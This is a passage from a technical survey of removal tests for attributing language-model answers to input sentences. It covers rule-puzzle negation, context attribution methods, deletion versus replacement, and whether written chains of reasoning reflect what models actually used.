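Tafjord and colleagues' ProofWriter names each unprovable statement separately. Its proof that Erin is kind would include the sentence "Erin is not rough" as a starting point. This is clearer than *PRover*'s node, but the proof still doesn't explain why Erin isn't rough. The two systems also treat unprovable answers differently. For "The radio is playing" in a circuit without a radio, *PRover* gives the shallowest branch of the search that fails, while ProofWriter writes "None". One failed branch is enough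 to show that a statement is unprovable only if there was just one way to prove it, because every possible proof has to fail.

The missing reasons also weaken the step-by-step check of ProofWriter's all-at-once proofs, in which the model sees only the sentences cited for a step. Tafjord and colleagues say that this check is only partial for steps with negation, because confirming that something has no proof requires the full theory. In Erin's case, the model would see only the rule about kindness, which gives no proof of "Erin is rough", so "Erin is kind" would follow and the step would pass. The step would still pass if the tester deleted "Erin is round", even though Erin would then be rough.

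A fuller record would also explain the failures. *An Infinitary and a Cyclic Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions* (2026) describes one such record, called a justification, as a graph that shows how the truth or falsity of a statement follows from the rules. To show that a statement is false, the graph needs only one failed condition for each rule that could have made it true. For Erin, there is one such rule, and it fails because she is round. "Erin is round" would then appear in the record, and its flip would no longer look like a mistake. Extra detail would not fix the mismatch for the circuit, because "The circuit has a switch" is already in the proof and deleting it still has no effect.

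Explanation tools for answer set programming differ in the same way. Eiter and colleagues give an example with two rules: old donkeys that aren't musicians are sold, and any donkey that isn't sold becomes a musician. To explain why one old donkey is sold, a system called xclingo links the sale only to the animal being a donkey and being old. Another system, xASP2, adds a node for the assumption that the donkey isn't a musician. This has to be assumed because the two rules refer to each other, and a solution in which the donkey is a musician and isn't sold is equally valid. Clark and colleagues excluded such loops from their puzzles. Deleting sentences can't create a loop, so this problem never arises in a removal test on a loop-free theory.

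### Testing an answer by adding sentences

A removal test can't show which absences an answer depends on, because the tester can't delete a sentence that isn't there. The tester can add one instead. In the first theory about Bob, "Bob is kind" is false because nothing in the theory makes him young. The theory's four people and seven attributes allow 28 possible facts, and it states ten of them. A tester can add each of the other 18 in turn. Setting aside "Bob is kind" itself, only "Bob is young" makes the statement true, so a model that depends on the absence of that fact should change its answer for that addition and none of the others.

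Adding facts one at a time can miss relevant ones, just as removing sentences one at a time can when there are multiple proofs. "Dave is blue" is false in the same theory, and Dave would have to be both round and big to become blue. Adding either fact alone leaves the statement false, so the tester has to try pairs, and 18 facts make 153 pairs.

Tafjord and colleagues trained a version of ProofWriter to find individual missing facts that would each make a statement provable. For "Dave is rough", for example, it correctly lists "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart". On theories from their depth-5 dataset, it got the complete list right for 93.5% of the statements. It found 98.7% of the facts that complete a one-step proof but only 78.1% of those that complete a five-step proof. In these small puzzles, a theorem prover can find the same facts by trying every possibility, which is how Tafjord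 and colleagues built their training data. A trained model would be more useful for ordinary text, where there is no finite list of facts to try. But it would only tell the tester what to add. The tester would still have to add the fact to see whether another model's answer depends on its absence.

True answers can depend on absences too. In the birds puzzle, "Arthur can fly" is true because Arthur is a bird and nothing makes him abnormal. Deleting sentences can show that the answer depends on "Arthur is a bird", but only adding a sentence such as "Arthur is abnormal" tests whether it depends on the absence of an abnormality. *DERELAB* (2026) tests language models this way. It gives a model the rule that heavy blocks are normally on the table and the fact that block A is heavy, so the model should conclude that block A is on the table. It then adds that block A is an exception to the rule,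 and the model should withdraw its conclusion.

If adding a sentence doesn't flip the answer, the original answer may still have relied on that sentence's absence. *PRover* gives an example that reverses the light bulb puzzle. The theory states that a circuit's switch is on but never that the circuit has a switch, so the circuit is complete under the rule for circuits without switches. Adding "The circuit has a switch" blocks that rule but lets the rule for circuits with switches complete the circuit, so a current still runs.

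Removing or adding sentences can fail to show that a model relied on a rule. Clark and colleagues mention a one-sentence theory, "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", from which their model would conclude that the car isn't working. They offer it as a case where negation as failure clashes with ordinary judgement. But under the closed-world assumption, "My car is not working" is true even with no sentences, because nothing proves that the car is working. So deleting the rule shouldn't change the answer, and neither should adding "My car has gas", even if the model applies the rule faithfully.

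An added sentence may also change an answer simply because it is new or prominent. Testers can check for this by adding irrelevant facts, just as Clark and colleagues deleted irrelevant sentences. If "Dave is young" changes the answer about Bob as often as "Bob is young" does, the changes are weak evidence that the model relies on Bob's youth.

### Which "not" does the model use?

All of these results depend on how the model interprets "not". The RuleTaker model learned negation as failure from its training examples, but a general language model may interpret the same rules differently. *PrologMCP* (2026) tested language models on rule puzzles in which "not X" is true if X isn't among the initial facts, even if the rules would let a reasoner derive X. In one puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini derived "Charlie is dull" from the rules and concluded that "Charlie is smart" was false. That answer is correct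 under standard negation as failure, but under the puzzle's convention the statement was true. Most of the stronger systems' remaining errors were on puzzles with negation.

A third reading accepts "not X" only if the theory states it or derives it, and treats everything else as unknown. The two mismatched deletions from earlier distinguish all three:

| "Not X" is true if | Bulb glows, after deleting "The circuit has a switch" | Erin is kind, full theory | Erin is kind, after deleting "Erin is round" |
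|---|---|---|---|
| X has no proof | true | true | false |
| X is not a stated fact | true | true | true |
| the theory states or derives "not X" | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The deletions that make the removal test a poor guide to proofs are therefore useful for finding out how a model reads negation. But a tester who assumes the wrong reading would mistake correct reasoning for an error. For example, a model that uses the third reading would change its answer about the bulb from "true" to "unknown", and a tester who expected negation as failure would count that as a false flip.

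The third reading also makes the logic monotonic again, because a missing sentence never counts as evidence for anything. Tafjord and colleagues used it in the open-world version of their puzzles. One puzzle has twenty sentences and the statement "The lion is not nice". The only proof of the statement uses two facts and five rules, including "If something chases the dog then it is not red". Deleting any one of those seven sentences would change a flawless reasoner's answer from "true" to "unknown", and deleting any other sentence would leave it unchanged. Removal tests can therefore match proofs even when the rules contain the word "not", and they stop matching only when a rule can use the lack of a proof.

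Telling a model which reading to use doesn't always work. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) contains 320 small scenarios, each with three sets of instructions for the same facts and rules. In one scenario, a computer service has passed its tests and needs approval before anyone can deploy it, but the record doesn't mention approval. Under the first set, missing facts are unknown. Under the second, they are false. Under the third, they are false only for the kinds of fact that the instructions list.

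DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 77.4% of the 192 scenarios where the instructions could change the answer. Across the six models tested, this second figure ranged from 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 99.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. The better models most often failed by answering "unknown" under the third set of instructions when they should have counted the missing fact as false.

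This matters for removal tests even when the rules contain no negation, because every deletion creates a missing fact. A model that changes its answer to "unknown" has responded to the deletion, even if the instructions called for "false". A tester who counts only changes to "false" would underestimate how much the model's answers depend on the theory. It would be better to count any change of answer as a flip and score the new answer's correctness separately.

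*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on theories that often contain loops of rules like the ones about the donkey. Logicians have several ways to treat such loops, and the prompts specified which one to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer right in the main test. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74% across models and treatments. The treatments agree on theories without loops, so a tester who uses puzzles like those of Clark and colleagues doesn't have to choose between them.

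Bao and colleagues also put the sentences of each theory in four different orders, which should not affect the answer. The answers varied across the orders in 54% to 67% of cases for the three open models, 15% for o4-mini, and at most 1% for the other two. A single deletion may cause fewer such changes, since four orders give a model more chances to change its answer and a deletion leaves the remaining sentences in sequence. But for models as unstable as the three open ones, a flip after a deletion may have little to do with the deleted sentence's content. Shuffling the sentences without deleting any would show how many flips to expect when nothing is missing.

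## Removal tests on large language models

The RuleTaker model had trained on many theories much like the ones in its removal test. A large language model has no such preparation for a contract or a page of search results with a sentence deleted. It may have already learned the deleted information during training, and the shortened text may be unlike anything in its training data. Testing every sentence also takes hundreds of runs if the text has hundreds of sentences.

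### Knowledge in the weights

No model can determine whether Bob is green without the theory. With ordinary text, the model may already have the same facts stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a page about pandas, a Python library for working with tables, states that version 1 has a function called df.append(). A model asked about this function may take the answer from the page, its weights, or both. Deleting the sentence from the page doesn't change the weights, so the answer may well stay the same.

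*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives this example and tests how much such knowledge affects attribution scores. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily check what a model has learned. The researchers got around this by teaching the models themselves:

1. They took 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of documents on the subject.
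2. For each question, they picked three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled the six, and had GPT-4o smooth them into one text without adding any facts.
3. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on the first collection but not the second. The fine-tuned model had therefore seen three of the six passages before.
4. They scored the passages with four attribution methods, on the model before fine-tuning and on the model after it.

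The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion. The methods were ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long inputs. TokenShapley uses the model's internal representations, whereas the other three use the probability of the response.

The researchers then compared how each method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. Half the weight in their measure depends on whether both rankings put the same passage first, a quarter on how far the top two overlap, and so on down the list. Identical rankings score 1, and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. The methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56. The lowest scores came from AttriBoT and TracLLM on the smaller Qwen model, where the rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed barely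 more than random ones would. Some of this reordering could come from fine-tuning itself rather than the knowledge it added. Repeating the comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much.

The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model already knew. They reasoned that if removing a relevant passage makes little difference, the model probably has the same information in its weights. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages but the original model couldn't. The best method labeled 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

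The choice of questions probably made this harder. The fine-tuned model could answer them all without help, so it didn't need the three new passages any more than the three familiar ones, and both kinds could get low scores for that reason. But testers face the same problem with real documents, where a low score may mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned the information in it.

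A low score can also mean that another passage contains the same information. On the larger Qwen model before fine-tuning, the passage that AttriBoT ranked first gave, on its own, 56% of the accuracy improvement that came from all six passages. Removing only that passage lost just 7% of the improvement. A tester who looked only at the removal result would conclude that the passage hardly mattered.

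The paper counts it as a failure when a passage's score changes because the model has learned its contents. But if reliance means counterfactual dependence, the score should change, because the answer no longer depends on the passage. The mistake is to read a low score as evidence that the model didn't use the passage, or that the passage doesn't support the answer. Someone who dropped low-scoring documents from a system's records could throw away the evidence needed to check its answers.

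Removal tests should use invented facts, such as facts about a made-up person named Bob, and the rules must also be invented. If the input says "Tweety is a bird" and "Birds can fly", deleting the second sentence may not change a model's answer, because the model learned in training that most birds fly. A rule like "Big people are rough" is safer because it isn't common knowledge.

Invented facts don't help someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer about a real contract. The tester can at least ask the question without the text. If the model still gives the same answer, a removal test that finds no effect is little evidence of whether the model used the text. Changing the fact in the text, as Abbas and colleagues do, can then help show whether the answer comes from the text or from training.

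### Deleting, masking and replacing

A removal test can delete a sentence, mask it, or replace it with other text. Deleting the sentence moves everything after it up, while masking hides it but leaves the later text where it was. These methods can give different results even when the model and the sentence are the same.

Deleting a sentence can make the rest of a passage hard to understand. In one passage that Liaw and colleagues used in an experiment, Marta Jensen catches a trout, and the next sentence begins with "Her brother". If a tester deletes the sentence about the trout, "her" no longer refers to anyone. The model may then become less confident because the text is confusing, even if the trout is irrelevant to the question. The rule puzzles avoid this problem because they repeat each name in full.

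Masking hides a sentence but leaves the rest of the text where it was. Liaw and colleagues mask words by blocking the model's attention to them, attention being the mechanism that moves information between words. Masking can still leave a pronoun with no one to refer to. Replacing a sentence keeps the text at its normal length, but the new sentence has content of its own. In a rule puzzle, it could complete a proof or, with negation, block one, so the tester would have to work out the right answer again.

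Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the choice between deletion and replacement matters. They studied tokens (words or parts of words) instead of sentences, and they tested other methods' explanations. One of their examples is a model that classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. An explanation based on the model's attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the important words. If only those two words remain, the probability is 0.72, and if the input is empty, it is 0.50. The share of the prediction that the two words preserve is

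(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

This number is hard to interpret alone, because any two words might preserve much of the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. With deletion, the explanation beat 46 of the 50 sets, a win rate of 92%. When they instead filled the gaps with words from other reviews, the win rate fell to 44%, slightly worse than a typical random set would do.

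They ran this test on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, always keeping the top 20% of tokens. The results for attention-based explanations include these:

| Model | Task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | Is a long film review positive? | 71.3% | 91.8% |

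The gap of almost 44 percentage points in the first row is the largest in the study and isn't typical. Across 21 combinations of model and task with short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points and the mean 4.6. Deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of these combinations, but replacement usually did on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages the input badly, while replacement at least keeps its length. They recommend using both methods and trusting a result more when the two agree.

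Removing a single sentence should cause less disagreement than this. Their test removes four fifths of the input, whereas removing one sentence from a theory of 19 removes about a twentieth. Their test also checks whether the remaining words are sufficient, while a removal test checks whether the missing sentence was necessary. So the 44 points show how much two methods can disagree, but don't estimate the disagreement to expect from deleting one sentence.

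Comparing with random selections is useful for any removal test. In 18 of 56 English results with deletion, the explanation had a win rate below 50%, meaning its chosen words preserved the prediction less well than most random sets did. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations "anti-faithful", which is a little strong for most of them, since only two of the 18 were below 40%. Without the random sets, nobody would have noticed that these explanations were no better than chance. Clark and colleagues' irrelevant deletions served a similar purpose. With ordinary text, a tester doesn't know in advance which sentences are irrelevant, but can still compare each deletion with deletions of random text of the same length.

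Researchers have known about the problem for some time. DeYoung and colleagues' 2019 ERASER benchmark relied on deletion alone and made no comparison with random words. In 2021, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* warned that unfamiliar inputs may harm every prediction, including those that never depended on the deleted words. It recommended training on inputs with parts missing. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method, also adapts the model to altered inputs, by fine-tuning it before the test. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, and the test then measures the adapted model, which may not rely on the same sentences as the original. Replacement does not change the model, and it works on models available only through a company's servers if they return probabilities.

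Removing a whole sentence probably does manageable damage to the input. Language models train on text of varied length and quality, including text with missing parts, and a document without one sentence is usually still a normal document. A tester could try deleting the sentence and, separately, replacing it with an irrelevant one of similar length, and conclude that the answer depends on the original sentence only if both changes have a similar effect.

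### The cost of many runs

A removal test on a report of 500 sentences takes 501 runs on a long text, and the tester may want to check many answers. Liu and colleagues reduce this computation in AttriBoT by combining three shortcuts.

The first way to reduce computation is to reuse earlier results. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting a sentence doesn't affect its computations for the text before it. The program stores those results in a key-value cache and only recomputes what comes after the deletion. If all the sentences have the same length, this saves about half of the computation on the document, without changing the scores.

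In the second shortcut, hierarchical attribution, the tester first removes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. For a text with ten paragraphs of ten sentences, testing the sentences of the top two paragraphs takes 30 deletions in total instead of 100. If two sentences in one paragraph have opposite effects that cancel out, the tester may never test them individually. But removing a whole paragraph can reveal the effect of a fact that the paragraph states twice, which deleting one sentence at a time would miss.

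The third shortcut is to compute the scores with a smaller model instead of the large one. This brings back the problem of stored knowledge, because the smaller model has usually learned fewer facts. If a passage contains a fact that only the large model has learned, the passage may score high because the smaller model needs it to answer, even though removing it would not change the large model's answer. The smaller model's scores should therefore be most reliable for invented facts, which neither model has learned.

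Other methods avoid repeated runs by tracing the answer back through the network in a single pass. You and colleagues tested two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that gave different scores for different orders of multiplication. On the language model BERT, the more recent version matched leave-one-out scores less closely than an older, simpler one did. Yet the more recent version does better on the usual tests, which remove words in order of importance and measure how much the prediction falls. A single-pass method can therefore do well on these removal-based tests and still be a poor substitute for leave-one-out.

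Liaw and colleagues take a more mathematical approach and prove how many runs are enough. Their method turns each deletion into a dial. At 0 the sentence is fully present, at 1 it is gone, and in between the model's attention to it is partly turned down. The output, such as the log-probability of the answer, then varies smoothly with the dials, and calculus can estimate the effect of turning any one of them to 1:

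1. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how a network's output responds to small changes, gives the slope for every dial at once. If the output changed in a straight line, these slopes would be the leave-one-out effects and the work would be over.
2. To correct for curves, the method moves all the dials together in a random direction and records how the slopes change. It repeats this for several directions and averages the results, leaving out the extremes.
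3. Some sentences still have uncertain estimates. For these, the method runs the ordinary test.

The number of model calls grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε sets the permitted error. Surprisingly, it doesn't depend on the length of the text. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can use fewer calls, apart from a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it has to track the curves as well as the output.

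The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. The effect of the dials is a sum of terms: those of order 1 involve one dial at a time, those of order 2 involve pairs (or one dial twice), and so on. Stability limits how large the higher-order terms can be. In the form that matters for the guarantee, there has to be a number α such that

size of the terms of order *r* ≤ α / 4^*r*

and the estimates are then within ε × α of the true values with high probability. The guarantee is useful when α is small, so the assumption in effect excludes texts in which many sentences have an effect only in combination.

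Proofs are a clear example of such texts. Take an idealized reasoner whose answer needs five critical sentences, and let its output be the product of how much of each sentence is left:

φ = (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)(1 − *w*₃)(1 − *w*₄)(1 − *w*₅)

The output is 1 when all five dials are at 0, and removing any one sentence makes it 0. Working out the terms shows that α must be about 117, although the output always stays between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1, ε must be less than 0.001, and the formula then gives a number in the thousands. For a theory of 19 sentences, the method would just run the ordinary 19 deletions. The method seems better suited to finding which of many documents contains a fact than to finding the premises of a five-step argument.

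The experiment was also very small. Liaw and colleagues used one prompt with twelve short passages and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The question was what color a new ceramic coating turns when heated, and only the seventh passage contained the answer. They directly measured the effect of removing that passage and used their method to estimate the effects of removing the other eleven. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires. But the experiment hardly tests whether the method can find a passage that matters, because they did not use it on the only one that did. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say that running all twelve deletions may be faster at this size.

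The result also applies to masking, because it comes from reducing attention to a sentence while leaving the other words in position. If masking and deletion give different results for a text, even a perfect estimate of one result won't give the other.

### Finding unsupported sentences in an answer

Removal can also test whether the source text makes the sentences a model writes more likely. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, used this to look for sentences that the retrieved passages don't support. Removing a passage should make a sentence less probable if the passage supports it, but should make little difference if the model made the sentence up.

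Bouke's simplest detector measures each sentence's average log-probability per token, once with all the passages and once with none, and flags the sentences where the difference is small. A fuller version also splits the passages into five pieces, removes one piece at a time, and trains a small classifier on the results and the sentence's length and predictability. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing would score 0.5. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions, TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

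| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all passages | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Fuller version | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The removal scores beat guessing but not the best alternatives. Their advantage is that they need no separate fact-checker. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the simple version still scores 0.717 on RAGTruth and uses about 1/47 as much computation as the judge.

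Bouke attributes the weak results on RAGBench partly to stored knowledge. A model can often answer a short factual question from memory, so a well-supported answer hardly changes when the passages are removed, and the detector flags it. Input length may also explain the results, since RAGBench has the longest inputs and the experiment truncated about a quarter of them. The question format doesn't explain them, because the fuller version scored 0.800 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

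On RAGTruth, features from removing everything at once scored 0.753, and features from removing one piece at a time scored 0.733. Combining them raised the score only to 0.763. Single removals may have scored lower partly because some evidence was repeated, so removing one copy left another in place. Removing single pieces is more useful for finding the source of a sentence. For each of 120 supported sentences, three people graded the passage whose removal mattered most. They judged that it fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

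These results are only indirect evidence of reliance, though, because none of the models that computed the scores had written the answers. A large drop shows that a passage supports a sentence, in that it makes the sentence more probable for the scoring model, but the model that wrote the sentence may have used a different passage or none. Using a separate scoring model makes the method practical for checking the output of a system whose internals outsiders can't see, but it can't show how that system reached its answer.

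### Deleting rules from reasoning problems

Rule puzzles avoid most of these difficulties, even for a large language model. In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2025) used such puzzles to compare the effects of removing a redundant rule and removing an essential one. They tested BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama.

All three models answered every question correctly, both on the original puzzles and after a redundant rule was removed. When an essential rule was removed, their accuracy dropped to near chance. The RuleTaker model showed the same pattern less strongly.

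The comparison doesn't show that models have become worse at detecting a missing premise. BERT is older than the RuleTaker model, and it needs further training before it can judge statements. The perfect scores suggest that the other two had also trained on puzzles of this kind. If so, all three may have learned patterns that work only on complete theories, as the RuleTaker model perhaps did with statements that looked almost provable.

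Accuracy near chance also doesn't show how often the models changed their answers, which is what a removal test measures. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) gives an example from a puzzle of the same type, in which Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. Without one of the rules, nothing proves that she is nice, but the other three statements are still true. A model that ignored the deletion would get three of these four questions right. If deletions changed the right answer to half the questions in a set, the same model would score 50%, the same as a model that guessed. But it would never change its answers after a deletion, while the guessing model often would. Counting changed answers as well as correct ones would therefore distinguish the two.

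Bao and Fu's result for contradictions is easier to interpret. When they added a sentence that contradicted the theory, accuracy fell to zero for all three models. Guessing would have produced some right answers, so the models must have been systematically giving wrong ones, plausibly because they kept their original answers when the scoring required different ones.

Bao and Fu also rewrote rules without changing their meaning, such as by changing "if A then B" to "if not B then not A". This is a good control for removal tests, because a model that reasons from the content should not be affected. A single rewrite had little effect on any of the models. When they combined two to five kinds of rewrite, BERT did as well as before and TinyLlama almost as well, but Qwen2's accuracy dropped substantially. Some of Qwen2's answers therefore depend on the wording of the rules as well as their meaning.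 This doesn't undermine Qwen2's deletion results, because deletion leaves the wording of the remaining rules unchanged, but it would matter for a test that replaced or rephrased sentences.

Rewriting the input without changing its meaning can change which deletions flip the answer, even for a flawless reasoner. The puzzle about Anne has one rule that makes green people cold and another that makes blue people cold. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* merges them into the equivalent rule that anyone green or blue is cold. If Anne is both green and blue, deleting either of the separate rules doesn't change the answer, because the other still makes her cold. Deleting the merged rule removes both routes and flips the answer. In ordinary text, writers can put two claims in one sentence or in two, so the number of flips depends partly on how they divide their sentences.

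## Whether a written chain of reasoning shows what the model used

Most large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, whether or not the user asks for it. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. For the statement "Bob is green", a chain might read:

1. Bob is big, and big people are rough, so Bob is rough.
2. Rough people are green, so Bob is green.
3. The statement is true.

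This chain cites the same three sentences of the theory that a removal test would find, puts them in order, and takes one run instead of fifteen. If testers could trust it, they would have little reason to remove sentences.

### The case for reading the chain

A written chain of reasoning is more trustworthy than the proofs from PRover or the all-at-once ProofWriter because it comes before the answer and can influence it. PRover's answer never depended on its proof, and the all-at-once ProofWriter wrote its answer before its proof.

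For some tasks, a written chain of reasoning has to show what the model used. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before writing something down. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers "maximally serial" tasks, where this limit matters most. It proves that replacing the chain on such a task with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content reduces the model's accuracy to what is possible without a chain. No training can prevent this, because the limit is on what the network can compute.

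The theorem is a strong argument that written chains help models solve hard problems, but it doesn't cover the small rule puzzles. The RuleTaker model answered over 99% of the deepest questions correctly without writing any reasoning, so a much larger model can presumably work out whether Bob is green before it starts its chain. The theorem also applies only to the chain as a whole. Even if a model needs to write down its intermediate results, the premises it cites may not be the ones it used to reach them.

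A written chain of reasoning can mislead a reader if the model reached its answer without using the chain, or if the chain omits something that affected the answer.

### Answers that come before the end of the chain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models need their whole chain of reasoning by cutting it off partway and making the model answer immediately. If that answer matches the one the model gives after the full chain, the model didn't need the rest of the chain to reach it. They found that models often reach their final answer before they finish reasoning.

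*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each answer after every step of newer models' reasoning. The models typically switched from changeable guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the chain ended. Later steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping once the answer had stabilized shortened the chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

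This is good evidence that the last part of a chain often has no effect on the answer, but weaker evidence about the earlier steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out that forcing an answer can hide the importance of a plan. If a model decides early to use a method that works but does the calculation much later, interrupting it just after the decision will still produce a wrong answer. The decision then appears to have made no difference.

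### Deleting one step at a time

A tester can also apply the removal test to the chain itself. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models and six tasks. After a model reasoned through a question, they split its response into sentences. For each sentence, they wrote a new prompt containing the question and all the other sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that reproduce the answer when the model is given each one alone.

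The table shows some of their results for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative and for solving school-level math problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Math: necessity | Math: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
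| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort these results into three kinds. They call reasoning genuine if the chain improves accuracy and individual steps are necessary, scaffolding if the chain improves accuracy but individual steps rarely matter, and decorative if the chain doesn't improve accuracy and individual steps aren't necessary. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning on the math problems was scaffolding, since the chain raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points but only 4% of deletions changed its answer. They conclude that most of the leading models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes the steps matter.

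### Are the other steps decorative?

The three-sentence chain about Bob shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model takes its answer entirely from the chain. If a tester deletes sentence 1, sentence 2 still states that Bob is green. If the tester deletes sentence 2, sentence 3 still gives the verdict, and if the tester deletes sentence 3, sentence 2 is enough. Necessity is 0%, even though the model uses only the chain. The same problem occurs in arithmetic when one step ends with "3 × 4 = 12" and the next begins with "12 + 5", because deleting the first step removes nothing the model needs.

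The question also stays in the prompt, so the model can answer it without the deleted reasoning. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote five reasoning steps about the film review "very, very slow", and its answer stayed "negative" whichever step the researchers deleted. GPT-5.4 could still read the review and judge it again, so we would expect this result whether or not it had used its reasoning the first time.

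Sufficiency tests have the same weakness. The prompt tells the model to rely only on the one step it receives, but also includes the review. Some steps also state the answer outright, and any set containing one will seem sufficient, so *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looks for such steps separately.

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that redundant reasoning could look decorative, but they argue that there would have to be an absurd amount of it. Suppose a model has *k* independent routes to its answer. They reason that deleting one step can disrupt at most one route in *k*, so

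necessity ≤ 1/*k*, which gives *k* ≤ 1/necessity

GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews is 0.1%, or 1/1,000. By the formula, the model would need at most 1,000 routes to produce this result. The paper takes it to mean at least 1,000, which would indeed be absurd. Two routes are enough for a necessity of zero, as in the theory where Bob's roughness is both stated and derivable. In this test, the two routes could be the review and the chain.

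The highest scores are also hard to believe. A review is either positive or negative, so random guessing after each deletion would change the answer about half the time. o4-mini's answer changed 88% of the time after deletions, and 91% of the time when the researchers kept every sentence and only shuffled the order. In the shuffled test, the model would have had to misclassify reviews it had just classified correctly, even though all of their text was still in the input. It seems more likely that many of its replies contained no usable answer and that the scoring program counted them as changes.

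A similar scoring error did occur elsewhere in the study. When Claude Opus sorted news articles by topic, the program that extracted its answers often picked up the wrong word. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, Claude's accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and its necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%. A scoring error may also explain why Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% of the film reviews right when it had to answer without a chain. Basu and Chakraborty tried three other prompts, got 0% each time, and concluded that the model can't do the task without reasoning, but guessing would get about half the reviews right.

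Even a real flip in the model's answer may be a mistake rather than a sign of good reasoning. For the review "very, very slow", MiniMax-M2.5 wrote in one step that "very, very" amplifies the sentiment. When the researchers deleted this step, the model switched its answer to "positive", which a careful reader of the review would not have done. Film reviews have no known proofs to show which flips are correct.

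The math results for DeepSeek-R1 are more credible, because a math problem has many possible wrong answers and guessing can't explain the pattern. But the model still had the problem in its input after each deletion, so a necessity of 91% also means that it usually failed to work out the missing step again. A stronger model might have used its chain just as much but filled in the missing step. The link to reinforcement learning is also doubtful, since the DeepSeek models in the test are distilled versions, trained to imitate the full R1 model's reasoning.

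*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a test that handles redundancy better. According to Basu and Chakraborty, its True Thinking Score averages a step's effect with the rest of the chain intact and its effect with the rest altered. A step can therefore score high even if it has a backup elsewhere in the chain, much as F does under random deletion. Across eleven models, the chains contained both steps that affected the answer and steps that hardly did. On one set of competition math problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored close to zero. In Basu and Chakraborty's test, more than 98% of the math steps from the previous Kimi model appeared unnecessary. The models and problems differ, but a gap this large suggests that the share of steps found to be "decorative" depends heavily on the test.

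### Letting the model continue without a sentence

A chain with a sentence cut out isn't a chain that the model would have written. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by having the model write the rest of the chain again:

1. Keep the chain up to a given sentence, and generate 100 continuations that include the sentence.
2. Generate 100 continuations from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something else in its place.
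3. Discard the continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when both groups have the same mix of answers:

importance = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

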